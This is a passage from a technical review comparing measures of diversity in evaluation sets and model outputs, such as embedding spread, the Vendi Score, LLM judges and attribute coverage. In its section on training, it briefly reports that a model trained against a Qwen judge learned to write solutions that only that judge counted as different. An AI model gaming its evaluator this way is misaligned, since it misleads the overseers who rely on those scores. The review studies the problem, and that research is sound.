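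Tevet and Berant also had language models generate sets at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. On replies, the unique-sequence score had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature, compared with 0.80 for Sentence-BERT and 0.81 for human ratings. They concluded that temperature mostly changes wording. Raising the temperature to get more varied items may therefore add little new content, although the models in this experiment were much weaker than current ones.

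The same experiment suggests that averaging over pairs loses information even when people make the comparisons. When raters judged the similarity of every pair of replies and the researchers averaged the results, the correlation with temperature was only 0.74, and the method cost three times as much as rating whole sets.

### Problems with the data

Later researchers found two faults in this data. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, examined the sets that models had generated at different temperatures. Exact duplicates appeared in 118 of the 203 story sets with human ratings (58.1%), 53 of the 203 reply sets and 35 of the 203 prompt sets. The human ratings for stories correlated at 0.817 with the number of unique responses. A score could therefore agree well with human ratings on these sets just by detecting identical strings.

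Ba and colleagues then kept only the 85 story sets with no duplicates. Across four embedding-based scores and five encoders, the correlations with human ratings were between 0.53 and 0.63. These correlations are moderate, and some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise in the ratings. The duplicates do not affect the accuracies in the table above, which come from sets that people wrote.

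The other fault does affect sets that people wrote. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure diversity by how well a language model can predict one response after reading the others. They found that workers had often chosen a dramatic response to rephrase, so the sets with little variety in content contained unusually surprising sentences. The fault occurs in McDiv_nuggets, a subset that Tevet and Berant selected so that word overlap could not be used to judge content. It directly distorts any score based on surprise, but its effect on embeddings, if any, is less clear.

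On that subset, Sentence-BERT was still 76% to 85% accurate, while the unique-sequence score was at chance. This is good evidence that embeddings detect some differences in content that word counts miss. But it is easy to tell five ideas from one idea repeated five times. A developer is more likely to compare a test that covers 60 concepts with one that covers 80.

### What PLDiv measures

Ba and colleagues also propose a different measure of spread, PLDiv. In its basic form, it connects all the embeddings into a minimum spanning tree, which is the network with the smallest total length that joins every item to the rest. It then adds up the squared lengths w of the links:

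PLDiv = ¼ Σ w²

For items A, B and C in the earlier example, the tree uses the links from A to B and from B to C, with cosine distances of 0.04 and 0.064. PLDiv is therefore (0.04² + 0.064²)/4, or about 0.0014. An exact copy of an item joins the tree through a link of length zero, so it adds nothing to the score.

This measure handles the example of the vaccine and moon-landing questions better than mean pairwise distance does, because the 50 copies of each question would add nothing to the score and only the link between the two questions would count. But squaring the lengths gives isolated items a lot of influence. An item with a link of 0.8 adds as much to the score as 64 items with links of 0.1, even if the isolated item is off topic.

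Ba and colleagues tested PLDiv on sets of 400 instructions written by people. They replaced up to three quarters of each set with close neighbours of the instructions that remained, and PLDiv fell from 115.5 to 92.7. PLDiv tracked the share of replaced instructions more closely than the other measures. But they chose the replacements by cosine similarity, so a measure based on embedding distances was almost certain to fall. The replacements also had an average similarity of only about 0.5 to the originals, so many of them may have asked for different things. The experiment shows that PLDiv responds to crowding in embedding space, but not that it measures how many distinct concepts a set contains.

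### The best evidence for embedding scores

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) reports the most favourable results. The researchers tested 12 diversity scores, mainly on a task where a model receives a few words, such as "dog", "park" and "walk", and writes plausible sentences that use them all. Three models wrote sets of four sentences. The researchers then made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases, and lowered the quality of others by shuffling words or asking for nonsense.

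GPT-4o then rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, five times over. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of sets for the same words, leaving out pairs with nearly equal ratings, and counted how often each score preferred the same set as GPT-4o. These are the results for a common word-overlap score, self-BLEU-3, and for average cosine similarity:

| Model that wrote the sentences | Word overlap, all sets | Cosine, all sets | Word overlap, well-formed sets | Cosine, well-formed sets |
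|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 48.4% | 76.9% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.7% | 80.0% | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 52.7% | 71.9% | 66.6% | 74.4% |

Over all sets, cosine similarity did far better than word overlap, but most of its advantage came from the shuffled and nonsensical sentences, which a developer would normally remove before measuring diversity. On well-formed sentences, cosine similarity led by 3 to 8 points for two of the models, and word overlap was slightly ahead for GPT-4-turbo. Other embedding scores did somewhat better. For example, the average distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour reached 80.2% on GPT-4-turbo's well-formed sets. On another dataset, in which models explain why a statement makes no sense, the best embedding score reached 77.4% and the best word-overlap score 77.3%.

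The reference judgements are also imperfect. Five trained annotators compared 70 pairs of well-formed sets, and GPT-4o's judgements matched theirs 80.6% of the time on average. If a score matches GPT-4o's judgements 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to GPT-4o's, it will match a person's judgements only about 68% of the time. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so no score could match all of them.

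The paraphrased sets are particularly useful because the number of different sentences in them is known. These are the average scores for sets by GPT-4-turbo, where higher means more diverse:

| Contents of the set | Different sentences, ignoring paraphrases | Average distance over all pairs | Average distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate sentences | 4 | 26.8 | 20.1 |
| Two separate sentences, and one in two versions | 3 | 22.0 | 12.4 |
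| Two sentences, each in two versions | 2 | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| One separate sentence, and one in three versions | 2 | 17.5 | 9.5 |

The average distance over all pairs falls as paraphrases replace distinct sentences, but halving the number of distinct sentences from four to two lowers it by only 25% to 35%. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is more sensitive to paraphrases, but it is three times as high for one of the sets with two distinct sentences as for the other. It is lowest when every sentence has a close paraphrase in the set, and a single sentence without one raises it considerably.

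Nonsense also increased spread. When GPT-4-turbo wrote deliberately illogical sentences, the average distance over all pairs was 42.0, compared with 26.8 for sensible ones. A generator that produces more malformed or irrelevant items could therefore appear more diverse. Developers should remove such items before computing the score.

### Different strategies or different phrasing?

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether diversity scores can detect differences in how a model solves a mathematical problem. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions differed meaningfully in the mathematical tools they used or in how they set up or represented the problem. For example, one solution might use coordinates and another a purely geometric argument.

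The researchers selected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems, with two same-approach pairs and two different-approach pairs for each problem. Two annotators from a pool of 17 people with engineering-related degrees judged each pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, though agreement was 91% in algebra and only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves.

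They compared these labels with two distance measures: the cosine distance between embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large recent encoder, and the share of two-word sequences that the solutions did not have in common. Both measures made errors in each direction. In one example, two solutions used the same property of a quadratic equation but different algebra, and both measures placed them further apart than two solutions that used different methods but similar notation.

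One cause is what Lee and colleagues call shared scaffolding. Most solutions to a problem restate its conditions, begin with the same steps and present the answer in the same format, whatever the approach. The researchers estimated how much vocabulary the correct solutions to each problem shared, and the median was 61.2%. On the half of the problems with more shared vocabulary, both measures were much worse at separating same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs. Scaffolding therefore has much the same effect as a shared template in test items.

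The other cause is rewording. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for instance by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes pushed same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs. Also changing the whole presentation, such as from a long explanation to a compact one, made little further difference.

### From one approach to two, and from two to three

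Lee and colleagues then tested sets of solutions instead of pairs. They used GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge to sort correct solutions into groups by approach. The judge matched 85% of the human labels, and differed from the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed. For each comparison, they formed two sets of four solutions to the same problem, one containing one more approach than the other. They recorded how often each diversity score was higher for the set with more approaches.

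The comparisons had three tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 compared one approach with two, tier 2 compared two with three, and tier 3 compared three with four. The scores did well in tier 1 but much worse in tiers 2 and 3. The pattern was the same for solutions from three models, for four other encoders and for a harder set of problems.

Some of this decline comes from averaging over pairs. Suppose that two solutions with the same approach are always a distance a apart, and two with different approaches are a larger distance b apart. A set of four solutions has six pairs. The number of pairs that differ in approach is zero with one approach, four with two approaches (two solutions each), five with three, and six with four. Going from one approach to two therefore raises the mean distance by 4(b − a)/6, while each further approach raises it by only (b − a)/6, so the signal in tier 1 is four times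 as strong as in the other tiers.

The problem gets worse in larger sets. If a large set contains k concepts in equal numbers, the mean pairwise distance is approximately

D = b − (b − a)/k

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.50, this gives:

| Distinct concepts k | Mean pairwise distance D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 0.460 |
| 100 | 0.496 |
| 200 | 0.498 |

Doubling the number of concepts from 100 to 200 raises the mean by only 0.002. A slightly broader range of topics could easily raise it more. If b rose from 0.50 to 0.51 for the set with 100 concepts, its mean would be 0.506, higher than that of the set with 200. When there are more than a few concepts, the mean pairwise distance is therefore a very poor measure of how many there are.

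Averaging is only part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues tested scores that do not average over pairs, such as the share of equations in a set that are unique, and these also weakened in tiers 2 and 3. On single pairs, cosine distance was the least accurate of three measures for all three models, and shared two-word sequences were the most accurate for two of the models. This is the reverse of what Tevet and Berant found, perhaps because short replies with different content tend to use different nouns and verbs, while two solutions to the same problem mostly use the same ones.

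Ba and colleagues found a similar weakness using a different method. They took 90 problems, each with two correct solutions, and gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the steps in the other. By the end, both solutions followed the same reasoning in different words, yet four embedding-based scores had fallen by only 0.7% to 9.0%. The falls were small partly because the researchers placed the steps in a network where many distances were fixed. A version of PLDiv that detects loops in the network fell by 59.5%, because two solutions that start at the same question, diverge and meet at the same answer form a loop. Most test items have no such structure, so this version won't help with them.

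### Training a model to be diverse

A score that is adequate for measurement can fail once a model learns to maximise it. Lee and colleagues studied this with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each correct solution. They measured diversity as the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions, again with GPT-5.2 as the judge. A small Qwen model averaged 2.30 approaches before training and 1.71 after ordinary training for correctness, the latter averaged over three runs.

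DQO, a method that adds a reward for spread in embedding space, preserved an average of 1.69 approaches over three runs, no more than ordinary training did. In a single run on a larger model, DQO ended with 1.51 approaches, compared with 1.76 for ordinary training.

Another method, DIVER, can reward solutions for having few words in common. Its measure of textual diversity rose during training, but 80.6% of the increase came from greater variation in wording among solutions that used the same approach. The measure uses word overlap, so this result is not direct evidence about embeddings.

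Rewarding the model for different approaches, as identified by an LLM judge, did not work either. The researchers used a cheaper judge, a Qwen model, during training and kept GPT-5.2 as an independent check. All three versions of the reward they tried led to fewer approaches than ordinary training (1.43 to 1.50, compared with 1.79 in the matching run). With one version, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge but by 38% according to GPT-5.2, because the model had learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge counted as different.

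Developers of test sets can run into a milder form of this problem. If they repeatedly revise a generator's prompt to increase its spread under one encoder, the prompt may end up producing unusual wording instead of new concepts. They should therefore report diversity using a different encoder or judge from the one they used to select the items.

These results all concern solutions to mathematical problems, not test items. Solutions to one problem necessarily share a topic, so scores might reflect distinct concepts better on a general knowledge test, where a new concept often brings new vocabulary. But a test of a single trait, such as sycophancy or power-seeking, is quite similar to Lee and colleagues' setting, because its items share a purpose and often a template, and they can differ in wording without testing anything new.

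### Human-written and model-written questions

The closest evidence from test items involves a dataset that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Anthropic released part of it, which contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 traits and abilities, such as a tendency to seek power or avoid being shut down. People wrote about a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest.

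In 2024, researchers compared human-written and model-written questions. For questions on power-seeking, a simple classifier using embeddings separated the two groups with 99% accuracy, but the researchers had difficulty telling them apart when reading random samples. A language model identified possible differences in formality, readability and topic. The human-written questions also had a consistent layout, while the model-written ones used a variety of headings, and an encoder might detect this difference.

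Combining the two groups could therefore increase the test's spread even if both covered the same behaviours. Separation in embedding space shows that the texts differ in some way, but the difference might be as trivial as a heading.

A more important difference between the human-written and model-written questions may have been how models answered them. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. But the researchers found inverted answer keys in the power-seeking category. If the 88% came from an inverted key, the correct figure would be 12%, and the model-written questions would have elicited less power-seeking than the human-written ones.

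The researchers then generated new questions with a more capable model, prompting it with topics from the human-written set. The classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, and the gap in responses fell to 2 or 3 points. This could mean the separation in embedding space reflected something relevant to behaviour. But they had changed both the generator and the topics, so the two improvements could have had different causes.

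They also proposed two measures of diversity based on embeddings. The normalised volume ratio is the volume of the smallest box that contains all the embeddings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the box depends only on the most extreme items in each dimension, so a single unusual item could enlarge it. Adding a thousand copies of an existing item would not change it.

The other measure, embedding diversity entropy, captures how evenly the embeddings vary in different directions:

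H = −(1/log d) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here d is the number of dimensions and pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. H measures how evenly the variance is spread across these directions, not how far apart the embeddings are. If every embedding moved halfway towards the average, the shares would stay the same and so would H. A set of close paraphrases could therefore score as high as a set of very different questions.

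The number of items also limits H. The researchers compared sets of about 180 questions, which can vary in at most 179 directions. With 1,024-dimensional embeddings, H therefore cannot exceed log 179/log 1024, or about 0.75, and most of the sets scored around 0.65. When the researchers compared their new questions with the original model-written ones, the volume ratio rose by 2.9% on average, indicating more diversity, while the entropy fell by 1%, indicating less. Both changes were small. The researchers advised caution and called the measures a first attempt.

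### When spread is informative

Spread is most useful for detecting severe repetition. If a developer changes a generator's prompt and the spread falls sharply while the encoder, template, topics and item length stay the same, the generator has probably started to repeat itself. Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of base models and finished models is similar, because every model answered the same prompts and the differences were large.

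Spread is much less informative when the sets come from different authors or generators, because differences in style can outweigh differences in content. It is also weak evidence that one large test covers more concepts than another. The table of k and D shows that this problem would remain even with a perfect encoder if the developer averaged over all pairs.

A developer can find out how much a score reveals about a particular test by building sets with a known number of concepts:

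1. Choose 40 items that reviewers agree test different things.
2. Have a person, or a model other than the generator, write three rewordings of each.
3. Build many sets of 40 items from 10, 20 or 40 of the concepts, with equal numbers of versions of each.
4. Compute the diversity score for every set.
5. Check how often the sets with more concepts score higher.

The sets with fewer concepts should use a different random selection each time, so that the results do not depend on a few unusual items. If sets with 40 concepts often do not score higher than sets with 20, a slightly higher score for a new generator is not evidence that it covers more concepts.

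## What other measures of diversity are there, and what does each one count?

The main alternatives to mean pairwise distance count dissimilar embeddings, groups of equivalent items, named attributes, or patterns in how models respond. Those that come closest to counting concepts also need a reliable judge, a list of concepts, or the responses of many models.

### Effective numbers

The Vendi Score (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) uses the similarities between items to calculate roughly how many distinct items a set contains. The idea comes from ecology, where a habitat's diversity is measured as its effective number of species. Ten equally common species count as 10, but the number is lower if one of them dominates.

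To compute the score for n items, a program fills an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair, using 1 for each item's similarity to itself. It divides K by n and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. They are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

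The score is n if all n items are at right angles to one another, and 1 if they are identical. Adding an extra copy of every item doesn't change the score.

Suppose a test consists of two copies of a question about vaccines and two copies of a question about the moon landings. If the two questions have a similarity of 0, the non-zero eigenvalues of K/4 are 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is 2. If a shared template raises their similarity to 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score falls to 1.65, even though the test still contains two distinct questions. The score therefore has the same weakness with templates as cosine similarity.

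The Vendi Score improves on the mean pairwise distance in one respect, because it depends on how features combine. Suppose the similarity between two items is 0.5 if they share only a topic or only a request, 1 if they share both, and 0 if they share neither. One sycophancy test has one item for each of the four combinations of two topics (vaccines and the moon landings) and two requests (agreement and a leaflet). Another has two copies of the vaccine item that asks for agreement and two of the moon-landing item that asks for a leaflet. The mean pairwise distance is 0.67 for both tests, but the Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first and 2 for the second.

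The Vendi Score also remains useful in larger sets. If every item tests a different concept and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the score rises from 19.4 for 100 items to 27.8 for 200, while the mean distance stays at 0.50. But the score is still far below the number of concepts, and it depends heavily on the background similarity. If pairs in the 100-item set had a similarity of 0.4 instead, perhaps because the items covered a broader subject, the set would score 30.1 and appear more diverse than the set of 200.

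With cosine similarity, the score also cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, so a set of 10,000 items embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can score at most 384. This limit lets the program work with a 384 × 384 matrix instead of a 10,000 × 10,000 one, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of items instead of the cube of that number.

### Rare items

The original Vendi Score gives little weight to rare items. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, illustrate this with a set that contains four classes of very unequal size, which scores only about 3. They introduce a family of scores with an adjustable order q:

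VS(q) = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

As the order q approaches 1, this becomes the original score. Lower orders give more weight to rare items relative to common ones. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators.

Low orders are riskier for test items because they also count small differences in wording. The table compares two invented sets of 100 items. One has 97 copies of a single item and three unrelated items, so it contains four concepts. The other has 100 paraphrases of a single item, with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair, so it contains one concept.

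| Order q | Four concepts, three of them rare | One concept in 100 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 78.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Infinity | 1.0 | 1.1 |

At q = 0.1, the score for the first set is close to the true number of concepts, but the score for the paraphrases is wrong by a factor of 78. Even the original score ranks the two sets in the wrong order. A developer would have to remove the paraphrases before using a low order, and an embedding filter cannot do that reliably.

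### DCScore

DCScore, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025 for synthetic datasets, uses the same similarity matrix but needs no eigenvalues. It measures how easily each item can be told apart from all the others:

DCScore = Σᵢ [ exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ) ]

When the temperature τ is low, an item that resembles no other contributes close to 1, and two identical items contribute about 0.5 each. With τ = 0.1, the test with two copies of each question scores 2.00 when the similarity between different questions is 0, and 1.96 when a template raises that similarity to 0.6. The template therefore lowers this score much less than it lowers the Vendi Score.

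However, the same temperature also makes paraphrases score higher. Two paraphrases with a similarity of 0.85 have a DCScore of 1.64, compared with a Vendi Score of 1.31. Raising τ to 1 lowers their DCScore to 1.07, but two completely unrelated items then score only 1.46. Choosing the temperature is much like choosing a similarity threshold, and a developer would need labelled pairs to do it well.

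### Do different encoders give the same answer?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, checked whether the Vendi Score depends on the encoder. They used five encoders to score six methods of getting a language model to propose scientific ideas, with sets of five proposals for each prompt. The encoders ranked the methods similarly, with an average correlation of 0.93 between MiniLM's ranking and those of the other four. But ideas from ordinary prompting scored 2.54 with MiniLM and 1.66 with BGE, so Vendi Scores from different encoders are not comparable.

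The agreement on rankings shows that the result did not depend on an unusual encoder, but it does not show that the score measures conceptual diversity. Most encoders learn from similar pairs of texts and are likely to share faults. If all five responded more to a new topic than to a new mechanism, they would agree on the wrong ranking. They also ranked only six methods, and the best one was well ahead. That method worked partly by showing each agent the drafts furthest from its own in embedding space, which probably helped it on a score computed from embeddings.

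Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to compare the new method with standard debate on 40 prompts. People judged the new method's set more diverse for 35 prompts, and its Vendi Score was higher for 38. The score and people's judgements agreed on 88% of the prompts, but always choosing the new method would have matched those judgements just as often. The comparison confirms that the new method produces more variety, but it is weak evidence that the Vendi Score can identify the prompts where standard debate produces more.

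### Groups of equivalent items

A more direct approach is to sort the items into groups that test the same thing and count the groups. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure a model's uncertainty, does something similar for answers to a question. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. With n texts and |c| of them in group c, the simplest version is:

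SE = −Σ (|c|/n) log(|c|/n)

The exponential of SE is an effective number of groups. A hundred paraphrases of one item score 1, as they should, if the judge recognises them all as paraphrases. But the measure also depends on how evenly the items are spread across groups. Ten groups of 10 items score 10, while one group of 82 and nine groups of two score only 2.4. A developer who cares about rare concepts should report the plain number of groups, which is ten in both cases.

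Entailment is a poor criterion for test items. Many items are questions or requests, which are neither true nor false. Even for statements it is strict, because a minor detail in one text breaks the equivalence. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica et al., 2025) reports that older, BERT-based entailment models often classified every pair of long sentences as different. The paper replaces entailment with an LLM judge, prompted with examples of what counts as similar for the task. Two texts are linked only if the judge calls them similar whichever text comes first.

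The result then depends on the judge. Ahmed and colleagues computed semantic entropy for 400 sets of 15 texts with three small models as judges, and the models' results correlated with each other at only 0.31 to 0.66. With correlations this low, a developer could reach different conclusions by changing the judge, although Ahmed and colleagues describe the measurements as consistent across judges. Larger models would probably agree more often.

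### When judgements are not transitive

Sorting items into groups assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. An LLM judge's matches may break this rule and form a chain like the one through the three letters to a landlord. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compare every pair and put all texts connected by a chain of matches into one group.

This is reasonable for 15 texts, but it can fail on a whole test set. Suppose that 1,000 items all test different things, and that the judge wrongly matches 0.5% of pairs at random. Each item then has about five false matches. By a standard result on random networks, these matches would connect about 99% of the items, so the method would find only about eight groups instead of 1,000. In a set of n items, a giant group starts to form once the error rate exceeds about 1/n. Real errors are more likely to occur between similar items, which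 would limit the damage, but 99.5% accuracy is still not enough to rule this failure out.

Complete-linkage clustering avoids such chains but still requires comparing every pair, which would take 999,000 calls for 1,000 items if each pair is judged in both orders. Comparing each new item with one representative of each existing group needs fewer comparisons, at most 200,000 if there are 200 groups, but the result depends on the order of the items and the choice of representatives.

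### Defining "different" for the task

NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark for the variety of models' answers, uses a trained classifier to decide whether two answers are functionally different, meaning that a user would see a meaningful difference between them. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) argues that what counts as a functional difference depends on the task. For example, two mathematical solutions differ if they use different strategies, and two stories differ if they have different plots or genres. The paper defines functional difference for each of eight kinds of task, and an LLM judge is given the relevant definition.

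They then had 11 people label 105 pairs of responses as the same or different, without showing them the task-specific definitions. The table shows how well each measure correlated with the majority label:

| Measure | All pairs | Tasks with one correct answer | Tasks with many correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three LLM judges with task-specific definitions | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
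| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Difference in vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

The LLM judges were clearly the best overall. Their advantage was greatest when the task had one correct answer, since two responses can give the same answer in very different words. In creative writing, embedding distance did better than two of the three judges. But each kind of task had only 15 pairs, so the differences between individual columns are uncertain.

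These results concern responses to a prompt, not test items. Jain and colleagues also left mathematical solutions out of the human study because the annotators lacked the necessary skill. Mathematical solutions are probably the category closest to test items that differ in mechanism, so the evidence is weakest for the cases that matter most to a test developer. The approach should still work for test items if the developer writes a suitable definition of when two items are the same. For example, two items could count as the same if a model that fails one would fail the other for the same reason.

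### Labelling items instead of comparing pairs

A judge can also describe each item once, which avoids most of the pairwise comparisons. Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) used this method to build *OBLIQ-Bench*, which tests whether search systems can find texts that share a hidden property. In one part, the system must find conversations in which an AI assistant made a particular kind of mistake. To create the queries, Tchuindjo and colleagues had language models:

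1. label the mistake, if any, in each conversation;
2. merge labels that described the same mistake;
3. compare each new type of mistake with the queries already in the benchmark, and reject it if it was a duplicate.

The last step seems easy to adapt to test items. The judge is given the candidate and the whole list of existing queries at once, so each candidate needs only one call. Under the prompt's definition, differently worded queries still count as duplicates if a researcher using either one would be looking for the same conversations.

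The number of distinct items depends on what the judge does when it is unsure. The prompt for merging labels favours keeping them separate, while the prompt for checking new queries favours calling them duplicates, including when one query is a more specific version of another. Under the second prompt, the judge would probably reject the angry version of the vaccine item as a duplicate of the calm one.

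An audit of another part of the benchmark suggests how much such rules matter. Tchuindjo and colleagues had grouped mathematical problems by the reasoning technique they require, with an instruction to keep a problem in its group when in doubt. In the audit, they dropped that instruction, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge each problem several times and took the majority verdict. This removed 41 of the 273 problems (15%). The audit also used a different model, so the rule change may not explain all of the removals.

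### Can embeddings shortlist pairs for a judge?

Developers can reduce the cost of an LLM judge by showing it only each item's nearest neighbours in embedding space. The mathematical part of OBLIQ-Bench suggests that this would miss many duplicates. The task is to find which of its 3,508 problems need the same technique as a given problem. Gemini-Embedding-2, the best encoder tested, placed only 40% of the correct matches among its 100 closest results, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B placed 29%.

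GPT-5.2 did much better when it could read the candidates. The researchers gave it a few hundred problems that included all the correct matches, and it placed 81% of the matches in its top 100, and 92% when it could also read the solutions. A language model can therefore recognise many of the matches that an encoder fails to find. Items from a single generator may be easier to match than these problems, because Tchuindjo and colleagues favoured techniques that appear in several branches of mathematics.

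They also tested whether embedding a description of the technique works better than embedding the problem itself. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 0.098 with the problems and 0.138 with descriptions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written without seeing the queries, on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1 (NDCG@10). It scored 0.276 with the descriptions originally used to form the groups, but that is an upper bound because those descriptions had helped determine the correct answers. Describing what an item tests before embedding it therefore seems to help, though not by much in this case.

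### LLM ratings of a whole set

The cheapest use of a language model is to show it the whole set and ask for a rating. Driouich, Cao and Thomas (2025), in *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation*, generated questions about the EU's AI Act with a new method and two simpler ones. GPT-4.1 then rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 10:

| Questions in the set | New method | Repeated rewriting of questions | Direct prompting |
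|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.6 |

The new method received the highest rating at every size, but all three methods' ratings rose as the sets grew. With 100 questions, the rewriting method scored 8.1, higher than the new method scored with 10. Ratings are therefore only comparable between sets of the same size, and a filter that removed real duplicates could lower a set's rating by making it smaller.

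Some of the increase may have been justified, because a hundred questions can cover more of the Act than ten. The new method's average cosine similarity also fell, from 0.36 for ten questions to 0.15 for a hundred. If the ten questions had been a random sample of the hundred, the expected similarity would have been the same, so the larger set probably drew on a wider range of passages.

What the ratings count is less clear. GPT-4.1 was instructed to consider variety of meaning, coverage of topics and differences in phrasing, so rewording could raise a rating without adding any concepts. A rise from 7.8 to 9.0 also doesn't show how many more things the set tests. In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, human raters struggled to judge more than about ten short responses at a time, and a language model may have similar trouble with a hundred questions.

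A developer can check the rating with the procedure described earlier, which builds sets of equal size from a known number of concepts. Repeatedly revising a generator to raise one judge's rating carries the risk that Lee and colleagues found in training.

### Coverage of named attributes

If developers know what a test should cover, they can list the relevant attributes and count how many items have each one. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, use this approach to assess synthetic tests for AI agents that call software tools. The developer chooses the attributes, such as the city and type of attraction in a test of travel recommendations. A person or a language model then assigns each item to one combination, such as museums in Austin. Attribute Diversity is the entropy of the shares pᵢ of items in each combination:

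AD = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of the distribution of items over combinations is at most log C, where C is the number of possible combinations. Paraphrases of an item add no new combinations, but they can change how evenly the items are spread across them.

The entropy can stay high even when a test has important gaps. Suppose a test has ten combinations, nine with 11 items each and one with a single item. Its effective number of combinations is 9.3. If a filter deletes the single item, this falls only to 9.0, although the test no longer covers one of the combinations it was supposed to. A list of the empty combinations would be more useful to the developer than the entropy.

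Attribute Diversity also depends on which attributes are listed. If the list for a sycophancy test includes topic and type of request but not the user's tone, adding an angry user does not change the score. But adding attributes multiplies the number of combinations. Five attributes with four values each have 1,024 combinations, so a test of 200 items would leave at least 824 of them empty. One way to keep the number manageable is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination.

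Wang and colleagues also compute a Vendi Score from the tools that each item requires the agent to use. To find the similarity of two sequences of tool calls, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from one. "Search, book, pay" and "search, book, cancel" differ by one substitution, so their similarity is 2/3. Rewording an instruction does not affect this score if the correct tool calls stay the same. But two items can require the same calls and still test different things, such as whether the agent will make a legitimate payment and whether it will make a fraudulent one.

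### Coverage of concepts inside a model

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts without a predefined list. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as legal language or an apology. *Uncovering Competency Gaps* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that existing benchmarks cover poorly or not at all.

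A developer could run every item in a test set through an open model and record which features become active. Coverage is then the share of relevant features that at least one item activates. This measure could reveal a concept the developer had not thought of, which Attribute Diversity cannot do. Someone still has to decide which features are relevant, since a test of sycophancy doesn't need to cover chemistry.

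Active features also show what an item mentions, not necessarily what it tests. A question asking for the definition of blackmail may activate the same feature as a scenario in which an agent could blackmail someone. Paraphrases can inflate the count because some features respond to formality or particular words. The count also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrower ones, so counts from different autoencoders are not comparable.

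### Redundancy in models' responses

Developers can also ignore the text and look at how models perform on each item. Methods for compressing benchmarks, such as tinyBenchmarks (2024), use the results of earlier models to select a small set of items that can stand in for the full benchmark. If two items always rank the models in the same order, the second adds almost nothing to the overall ranking.

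This approach can detect duplicates that embeddings miss. If the question about a nurse who steals painkillers and the one about a warehouse worker who steals phones are equivalent, models should perform similarly on both, despite the different vocabulary. It can also keep items that an embedding filter would wrongly merge, such as two sycophancy items with opposite stances, as long as the sample includes models that always agree with the user.

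However, items can have similar results for unrelated reasons. For example, the weakest models may fail both an easy algebra question and an easy history question while all the others answer both correctly. The method would treat the two questions as redundant, which is acceptable for ranking models by general ability but not for finding out what each model can do.

A more serious problem arises when only one unusual model fails an item. Suppose that two items rank m models in the same order, except that one model comes first on item A and last on item B. Every other model moves up one place. The rank correlation between the two items is then

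ρ = 1 − 6/(m + 1)

The correlation is 0.45 with 10 models and 0.94 with 100, so with 100 models, a method that removes items with correlations above 0.90 would discard one of the two items. If it discards item B, the test no longer shows that the first model has a severe weakness. Adding more models makes such a removal more likely, since each model has less influence on the correlation.

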